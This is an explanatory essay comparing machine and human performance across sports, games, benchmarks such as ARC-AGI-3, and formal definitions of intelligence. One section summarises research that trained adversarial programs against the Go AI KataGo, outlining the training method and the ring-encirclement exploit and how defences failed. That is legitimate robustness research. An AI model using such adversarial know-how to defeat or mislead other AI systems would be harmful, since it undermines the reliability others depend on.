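Before the August Games, Honor lengthened Lightning's legs from 95 to 105 centimetres, and in a test the robot ran 100 metres in 9.32 seconds, according to Shah (2026), in *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record in test run*. Lightning therefore ran the half marathon and the sprint with different bodies. A person who moves from long races to short ones has to adapt by training, whereas engineers did much of the adapting for Lightning by rebuilding it.

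### Drone races

Drone racing puts people and machines on more equal terms, because both can fly nearly identical aircraft. A human pilot steers the drone through a series of gates by remote control, wearing goggles that show the view from its camera.

Swift, from the University of Zurich, was the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced it against three champions on an indoor course with seven gates, using drones of matched weight and thrust. Swift won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest race time.

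Swift's victory was narrow. If it and its opponents were evenly matched, Swift would still score at least this well about one time in five by chance, although its fastest time is separate evidence of its speed. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and only two from flying more slowly.

Swift and the pilots had different sensors, and each side had some advantages. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, against about 220 for the pilots. It also had an inertial sensor that measured the drone's acceleration and rotation, which the pilots could not feel from the ground. But Swift's camera took only 30 pictures a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120. Swift knew where the gates were and had practised in a simulation of the course, while the pilots had a week to practise on the real one. The races did not test responses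 to a gate in an unexpected place or a change in the light.

Later races removed some of the machine's advantages. At an Abu Dhabi championship in April 2025, the autonomous drones had to navigate with a single forward-facing camera, much as a pilot does. An entry from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League there. At the next championship, in January 2026, the pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat the TII Racing team's autonomous drone.

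The machines can beat some of the world's best pilots, but the last of these results does not meet the standard of being better than every human. A fast drone is also much narrower in its abilities than a human pilot, who could start flying an unfamiliar course within minutes of arriving.

### Table tennis

Table tennis is a harder test for a robot because an opponent can change the speed, direction and spin of every shot. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues at Google DeepMind put a robot arm on rails and had it play 29 people it had not played before. The robot beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players, but lost to every advanced player.

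The robot could not serve, so under the match rules the human always did. Opponents found other weaknesses during play, and the better players exploited the robot's trouble with backspin.

Sony AI's robot Ace has since done much better. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (2026) describes matches under official rules in which Ace won three of its five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. Sony says the robot has beaten professionals since then. Ace watches the ball through a ring of cameras around the court and can measure its spin directly, whereas a person has two eyes and has to judge the spin largely from the movement of the opponent's bat. Some of Ace's skill therefore depends on the cameras installed around the court, and it would lose that advantage at a table without them.

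At the Beijing Games, robots played table tennis without remote control, and a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the final 11–0, 11–7, according to ABC Color's *Del "breakdance" a la fábrica* (2026). The opponent was another robot, so we can't tell from this score how well either robot would play against a person.

### Chess and Go

Board games come closest to an equal contest of decision-making. Both players see the whole position and take turns under the same time limits, and neither strength nor reaction time matters much. A person can even move the pieces for the machine, as a member of DeepMind's team did when AlphaGo played Go in public.

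IBM's Deep Blue lost to the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in 1996 and beat him by 3½–2½ in May 1997. It could examine about 200 million positions a second. The organisers did not equalise preparation. IBM's team could study decades of Kasparov's published games and adjust the program between games, but did not give him Deep Blue's recent games. IBM declined a rematch.

A one-point win over six games is weak evidence that a machine is better than every human, and some people reasonably doubted that Deep Blue was. What settled the question was the record of later programs. The Elo rating system predicts a player's average score per game, with a draw worth half a point, from the gap in ratings:

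expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached. The chess engine Stockfish is rated roughly 3600 on the lists that rank programs. With a gap of about 720 rating points, Carlsen would be expected to score 1.6 points in 100 games. The programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs, so the two scales do not match exactly, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

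Machines took longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess because Go has far more legal moves per turn and it is harder to judge who is ahead. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by 4–1 in March 2016, and a later version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by 3–0 in 2017. Lee won his one game after an unexpected 78th move, to which AlphaGo responded badly. Even many victories show only that a program can beat the kinds of play its opponents tried, and amateurs later beat top Go programs with unusual tactics.

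The organisers of chess and Go matches fixed everything in advance, because a board game is completely defined by its rules. These matches are therefore the clearest evidence of superhuman skill, but also the least like ordinary work, where people often have to find out what the task is.

### One machine at several tasks

A contest can show that a machine is better at a task under the rules, but it does not measure performance on any task outside them, however large the margin. People easily forget this because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who runs 100 metres in under ten seconds can almost certainly also stop, turn round, open a door and climb steps. The same inference fails for a robot whose makers have removed its hands.

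Practical tasks made up 21 of the 51 events at the Beijing Games. Robots restocked shelves, fed parts to an assembly line and connected charging cables to cars. Remote control was allowed in these events but carried only half the scoring weight, according to People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). ABC Color reported that the robots moved far more slowly in the shop and the factory than on the track, and needed several attempts at some precise hand movements.

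In one of the best results, a robot from the team LinkerBot drove 18 screws in five minutes without human help, or about one every 17 seconds. No person did the same job alongside it, so the result measures progress among robots but doesn't show how they compare with a human fitter. Galbot's robots won the home, restaurant and retail events, but its founder, Wang He, told Global Times that a robot's success rate may drop when it meets unfamiliar objects or surroundings.

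Michael Milford, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, called the competitors "capable in very specific and somewhat contrived events", quoted in Boston 25 News' *2,000 humanoid robots take part in robot olympics* (2026). The case for the Games is that organisers can make events less contrived each year, and have started to. The 2026 programme included a combined event that required robots to handle objects, carry things steadily and move heavy loads along a 100-metre track, according to 阳 (2026), in *机器人“全自主”奔跑！世界人形机器人运动会再升级*.

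Walter suggested the decathlon as the next human record to attempt, because its ten events require speed, endurance, strength and coordination in one athlete. It would test breadth much better than a sprint, if engineers could not change the robot's legs, hands or software between events. Even then, a win would show only that the robot could do ten tasks its makers knew about in advance.

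## Tests of whether superhuman skill carries over to new tasks

To test whether a machine's skill in a contest carries over to anything else, a researcher has to change something, such as the layout, the opponent or the whole task, and measure the skill again. This carryover is called transfer.

Narrow systems have usually done badly on tests of whether their skill carries over to new tasks. General-purpose models improved so quickly on these tests in 2026 that scores from March were a poor guide to scores in September.

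### Breakout with the paddle moved

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on the standard game and then tested it, without further training, on versions with the same physics but a different layout. The agent used A3C, then a leading method for learning by trial and error from the points scored. The team compared it with their own design, the Schema Network, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects and uses those rules to plan.

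| Version of the game | A3C, from the screen image | A3C, with objects also labelled | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A person who can play Breakout would barely notice if the paddle were moved up slightly. The A3C agent had apparently learned which movements scored points for a particular arrangement of pixels, but not that the paddle deflects the ball.

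This is limited evidence about superhuman machines. The agent trained on only 200,000 frames, less than an hour of play at 60 frames a second, and nobody showed that it was superhuman. Kansky and colleagues also don't give its score on the standard game, so we can't tell how far the score fell. They worked for Vicarious AI, which developed the rival method. Still, the Schema Network's results show that poor transfer was a fault of this kind of agent and not of machines in general.

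More varied training also helps. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels of a platform game and tested them on new levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on the new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and a gap remained even after training on 16,000.

### Unusual strategies against Go programs

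The Go program KataGo is a better test case, because it is far stronger than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program with the sole aim of beating it:

1. The attacker played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that its opponent played as it did.
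3. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first attacker found a trick that made KataGo pass too early and lose under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written patch and trained another attacker against the patched program. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the different weakness that this attacker found. The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones in turn. KataGo could save the ring at many points but does not, and its estimated chance of winning stays high.

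Amateurs easily beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Strong human players have also learned the ring trick and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help. KataGo is better than everyone who plays in the usual way, but it isn't reliably better than a strong player who knows the trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training games. For the second, the researchers put another version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against that attacker. For the third, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network. All three defences failed against newly trained attackers. The table gives results for KataGo before and after the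 first two.

| Program attacked | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further training of this kind | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

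More search and more training made KataGo harder to beat, but attackers could still beat it at every level of search and training the researchers tried. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with as few as 64 search steps per move, so it was superhuman against ordinary opponents in every row of the table. Training the new attacker in the fifth row took less than 5% of the computing used to train its opponent.

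Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that learns by playing against itself meets only opponents that play the way it does, so its training may never expose the error in how it judges these rings.

Comparing KataGo with people on these tests is arguably unfair, because no human champion has faced an opponent who practised against a frozen copy of them, and people might have similar blind spots. But even a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, whereas KataGo needed a lot of retraining and still lost to variations that look almost the same to a person.

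### AlphaZero's retraining

DeepMind's AlphaZero seems to be an example of superhuman skill carrying over to new tasks, since it mastered chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero started from little more than the rules of each game and beat the best existing program in all three. In 1,000 games of chess against the Stockfish of the time, it won 155 and lost 6.

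But the team trained a separate network for each game, starting each from random settings. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, on thousands of specialised chips. The algorithm was general, but each trained player was as narrow as Deep Blue, and the chess network could not play Go at all.

A reusable method is still valuable because engineers don't have to start again for each task. But it needs a task with clear rules, a score and a fast simulator. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games, about 200 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for 60 years. Few ordinary jobs can be simulated that easily.

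*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a single network trained on many tasks at once, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. Gato handled a much wider range of tasks than AlphaZero but was much weaker at any one task.

### General-purpose models in mathematics and persuasion

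Today's general-purpose models got their breadth mainly from their training material. Developers first train a model to predict text on nearly every subject people write about, then train it further on tasks such as programming and mathematics. This breadth makes it harder to tell whether a task is new to the model, so the best tests use questions that have been kept secret.

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of mostly unpublished math problems with definite answers that a computer can check. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, are research-level and could take a specialist weeks. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.

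This score is the share of problems Astra solved and does not directly compare it with people. Epoch compared people with OpenAI's o4-mini on easier FrontierMath problems in *Is AI already superhuman on FrontierMath?* (2025). Eight teams of mathematics students and experts, with four and a half hours and internet access, averaged about 19% on 23 problems. o4-mini scored about 22%, but the teams together solved about 35%. Astra is much stronger than o4-mini, and the Tier 4 problems come from so many specialities that probably no single mathematician could match its score. The score doesn't measure how well Astra chooses problems worth solving.

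No chess engine has ever been good at a skill as different from chess as persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations are the stronger evidence, because people gave real money and didn't just report a change of opinion.

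But people have written a huge amount about both mathematics and persuasion, so neither result shows how well a model performs on unfamiliar tasks.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designed to test this. François Chollet, who co-founded it, holds that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. The foundation describes the games in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

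Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so the test partly measures transfer. The designers also checked that the games differ. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (actions by the human baseline / actions by the AI)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%, but the testers stop an AI at five times the baseline to save money. An AI that beats the baseline gets only a little extra credit. Later levels count for more.

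The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean a typical person solves them all. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. Most of the games behind the scores below are "semi-private", meaning the foundation shows them to models during testing but has not published them. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model can remember.

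| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | semi-private | 99.9% |

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to stay well ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. The human testers were about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles. The comparison therefore shows that Astra is better than a typical person at these games, but not that it is better than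 everyone.

It is also much more expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $340 a game. A human tester earned about $13 for each game attempted and another $5 for each completed.

### Why the harness changes the score

Astra's two scores differ mainly because the two setups retain different information between moves. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. When the record gets too long, the adapter condenses it, which is called compaction.

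When OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July, it found that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief comments. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. At one character per cell, the record could hold at most about 42 pictures of the 4,096-cell grid. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games and cut the text it produced to about a sixth.

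Keeping the reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the gain. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning was set to "none". At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so most of the gain presumably came from how the adapter handles the rest of the record.

A harness can also raise a model's score by supplying a strategy that suits some games and not others, much as factory engineers supply part of a robot's skill by arranging its workplace. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which researchers built harnesses after studying three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

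The Provider Adapter seems different because it improves the model's memory rather than giving it advice about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation, but ARC Prize's description of the adapter doesn't support that claim for this test.

The right score depends on the comparison. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7% is the score to compare with the 0.5% from March. For a comparison with people, 99.9% is probably fairer, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate. They admit that this is odd, like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

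A model may also have seen similar games in training. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games and may have been trained on material about them. Near-perfect scores on the public games are therefore weak evidence that a model learned something new. The semi-private games are a better test because they are deliberately different from the public ones, but a developer could still train a model on large numbers of invented games in the same style.

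Astra's result is strong evidence that a general-purpose model can learn the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game from experience, but weaker evidence about how it would handle unfamiliar situations in ordinary life. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people thinking aloud as they played, recommends that future tests include games in which familiar assumptions turn out to be wrong.

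### General-purpose models at chess

In chess, general-purpose models can lag far behind narrow ones. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for general-purpose models, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the match, estimated o3's rating at about 1200 and Grok's at about 800. The chess engine Stockfish is rated about 2,400 points higher than o3, and the Elo formula predicts that o3 would score about one point in a million games against it. The formula isn't reliable for gaps this large, but in practice o3 would lose every time.

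o3's rating shows that a model can be very good at mathematics while playing chess no better than a casual club player. Models have improved a lot since o3, so its rating is not a good estimate of how well GPT-6 Astra plays.

This weakness doesn't come from the type of network. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on positions from 10 million chess games, with evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people online, without looking ahead. But it was trained only on chess, while very little of the general-purpose models' training was on choosing good chess moves.

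A general-purpose model with access to a computer could also run Stockfish or write its own chess program. Astra did something similar in an additional ARC-AGI-3 trial that allowed it to write code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols, and it checked its predictions against the game. A model that can build or use narrow tools has less need to be good at everything itself, but it still has to identify when a tool would help and check whether the tool is working.

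### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Housework is a harder test of transfer for robots than factory work, because every kitchen is different. In 2025, the American robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 on two-armed, wheeled robots in homes that were not in the training data. The jobs included putting dishes in a sink, clearing clothes off the floor and making a bed.

The model had learned from about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and pictures and text from the web. In the company's tests, the model performed better in new homes when its training data covered more homes. With about 100 homes, it did about as well as a version that had also trained in the test home. As with the platform games, more varied training improved performance in new settings.

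The robots still made mistakes that a child would not. They struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles, sometimes hid the spill they were meant to wipe behind their own arm, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times. The company ran the trial itself, chose fairly simple jobs and did not time people doing the same work. The results show that the robots' skills carried over to new homes, but at a level far below an ordinary adult's.

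Some of the difficulty lies in the robot's body. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried NEO, a household humanoid from the company 1X, while a person controlled it remotely. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The operator knew how to load a dishwasher, so better decision-making software would not have removed the delay.

### Whether scores on different tests rise together

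People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a common factor, *g*, which typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in people's scores on a set of tests. If AI models showed the same pattern, a high score in mathematics would be a reason to expect high scores in other subjects.

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. It found that the scores were positively correlated and that a general factor fitted them well. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single factor explained about 80% of the variation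 between models on a set of standard tests.

The size of such a factor depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the largest factor's share of the variation is:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.3, the share is 36%, and with a correlation of 0.7 it is about 73%.

When test scores share a large common factor, someone who knows a model's scores on several tests can make a good guess at its score on another of the same kind. The guess will be imperfect because models also have their own strengths and weaknesses. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI found a second pattern, typical of Anthropic's Claude models, of being relatively good at long tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics.

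The factor does not prove that models have a single general ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and reading skill rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, a collection of AI models includes small old ones and large new ones, and more computing and better training data improve almost every score. Psychologists usually avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. A closer equivalent for AI would be to compare models of similar size and date and see whether those better at mathematics are also better at everything else.

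The samples also include only models that can attempt all the tests. Researchers leave out the chess engine Stockfish, for example, because it can't read the questions. If they added chess engines, protein-folding programs and factory robots, and scored each one zero on every test outside its field, the common factor would be much weaker.

Factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model lacks. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. If all the models in a study score zero on a test, it has no correlation with any other test, and researchers have to leave it out. So a set of models could have a very strong common factor even if none of them could remember what it had learned the day before.

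## Formal measures of general intelligence and how specialists score on them

The common factor in a set of test scores depends on which tests the researcher includes. Some computer scientists have tried to remove this dependence by defining intelligence mathematically, across every task a computer program could generate. Their formulas also let researchers compare a specialist, such as a chess engine, with a generalist.

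### Legg and Hutter's measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program, and an environment is whatever it acts on. The environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the player earns a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good player would notice after a few rounds and change the guess.

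The agent's score adds up its results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, provided that its total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

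Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much. Equal weights would not work because there are infinitely many environments.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of trying the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. The test's author marks 10 as correct only because the rule behind it is simpler.

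Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An elaborate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy.

### A toy case with four tasks

Suppose there are only four tasks, A to D, with complexities of 2, 3, 4 and 5. A generalist scores 0.5 on each. One specialist scores 1 on task A and 0 on the rest, and another scores 1 on task B and 0 on the rest. The table shows what each task adds to each agent's total.

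| Task | Complexity | Weight | Generalist | Specialist in A | Specialist in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.125 |
| C | 4 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.469 | 0.234 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The generalist easily beats the specialist in B but narrowly loses to the specialist in A, because task A carries more than half the total weight. To overtake that specialist, the generalist would have to score at least 0.54 on every task. Adding one task at each higher complexity, without end, would help little, because the generalist's total would approach 0.25 but never pass it.

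The full measure covers so many environments that a specialist rarely benefits in this way. Legg and Hutter apply it to IBM's Deep Blue, which is excellent at chess and bad at everything else. Chess is also fairly complex, so it gets little weight. If the shortest program for its rules took 1,000 bits, its weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and even perfect play would add practically nothing to the score. Complex environments can still matter as a group because they far outnumber simple ones, but chess is the only one Deep Blue can play.

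By this measure, Deep Blue ranks below a very basic learning program. That program keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after each observation, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. It would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it can use simple patterns in almost any environment. The ranking makes sense for generality, but it would be a poor guide to how impressive or useful each machine is.

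People might not score very highly either. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses, and they leave open whether some learning programs might score higher than people.

### Why the score depends on the programming language

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because nobody can calculate complexity in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those may run for ever, and no method can always identify them. Legg and Hutter therefore present the formula as a definition rather than a test. They suggest approximating it by generating random environments, trying the agent in each and weighting the results. Legg and Veness later developed an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

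A more serious problem is that a task's complexity depends on the programming language used for the shortest program. Changing the language changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a task's weight by about a million. In the toy case, a language that made A the most complex task and D the simplest would cut the score of the specialist in A from 0.25 to 0.031 and leave the generalist's at 0.234.

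Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a different language can change the ranking of agents, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the language is simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter co-wrote, shows that an unfavourable choice of language can have a large effect. It concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its observations, favours the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI has the highest possible score under the original weights. Under other weights of the same general form, its score can fall almost to the minimum, while any policy that a computer can carry out can score close to the maximum.

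A chess program follows such a policy, so it would rank near the top under some choice of language. That language would be very contrived, but there is no agreed way to pick the right one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore makes the choice of weights an explicit part of the definition.

Even under favourable weights, the most general agent is not the best at every task. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a passenger in a self-driving car would be much safer with a purpose-built driving system than with AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads, although the driving system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. AIXI also cannot be built, because its calculations cannot be completed. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter both co-wrote, still treats AIXI, or "Universal AI", as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum of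 machine intelligence.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Legg and Hutter do not care how an agent gets its results. An absurdly large table of stored answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked across a wide range of environments. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, takes nearly the opposite view, and puts the idea behind ARC-AGI-3, that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills, into mathematical form. In outline, his formula is:

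intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

- Value is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task.
- Skill is how well the system's solution performs in test situations after training.
- Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of an adequate solution that cannot be worked out from the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training examples.
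- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
- Experience is the amount of relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with three points on a line, showing that the simplest rule that fits past examples can leave out information needed for new ones. The training examples are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". One of the simplest rules that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, but it is longer.

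Suppose two systems master the same task, with value and skill both set at 1 in the formula. Each starts with priors of 0.1, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. The quick learner needs 1.1 units of experience and scores 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. The slow learner needs 2.3 units, because it has to see much of the information again before absorbing it, and scores 0.6/2.4, or 0.25. The quick learner is therefore twice as intelligent by this measure, although both end up equally skilled.

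Under this measure, a program that already contains the solution to a task scores zero, because nothing is left to work out. Deep Blue therefore gets almost no credit for chess, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula gives it a full score for chess but multiplies that score by a tiny weight.

Chollet's formula can't be calculated exactly either, because it also uses the lengths of shortest programs. He adds that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. This makes general-purpose models very hard to score. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of GPT-6 Astra's prior knowledge was relevant to ARC-AGI-3, so its near-perfect score on that test can't be converted into a value for the formula.

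### How rules and data can buy skill

Chollet argues that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task without making it more general, for example by building in the answers. A noughts and crosses program that stores the best reply to every position will never lose, but it can't play on a four-by-four board. Chollet compares such a program to the paper on which someone has written a proof. The intelligence was in the person who worked out the solution, who could also have solved many other problems.

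Adding training data can have the same effect. Imagine a program that works as follows:

1. It stores a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good action for each.
2. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar one in its store.
3. It takes the action recorded there.

With enough examples, nearly every new situation will closely resemble a stored one, so the program can become extremely good at the game. But its way of judging similarity never improves. If the rules change, the stored actions may all be wrong, and the program cannot work out better ones.

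Chollet's main example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public getting access, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet concluded that the deep learning systems of 2019 were probably much like the look-up program, though he allowed that later ones might generalise better. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 suggests that some later systems do generalise better.

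Large amounts of data can also make a program broader, as they did for general-purpose models. Chollet argues that a high score on a task the developers knew about in advance can't show whether the program has become broader.

### From general ability to chess and back

For decades many researchers expected a champion chess program to reveal a lot about human thought. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involved planning, evaluation, memory and several varieties of learning. It seemed to follow that anyone who built a champion chess program would have to build those abilities first. Chollet's explanation of why this was wrong goes roughly like this:

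1. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that also work for many other things.
2. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of general ability in a person.
3. A machine can play chess without those abilities, by searching through enormous numbers of moves and scoring the positions they lead to.
4. Engineers who aim only at winning will take whatever shortcuts work, because nothing in their goal rewards general ability.
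5. There is a path from general ability to chess, since a good general learner can learn the game, but there is no clear path from a chess program back to general ability.

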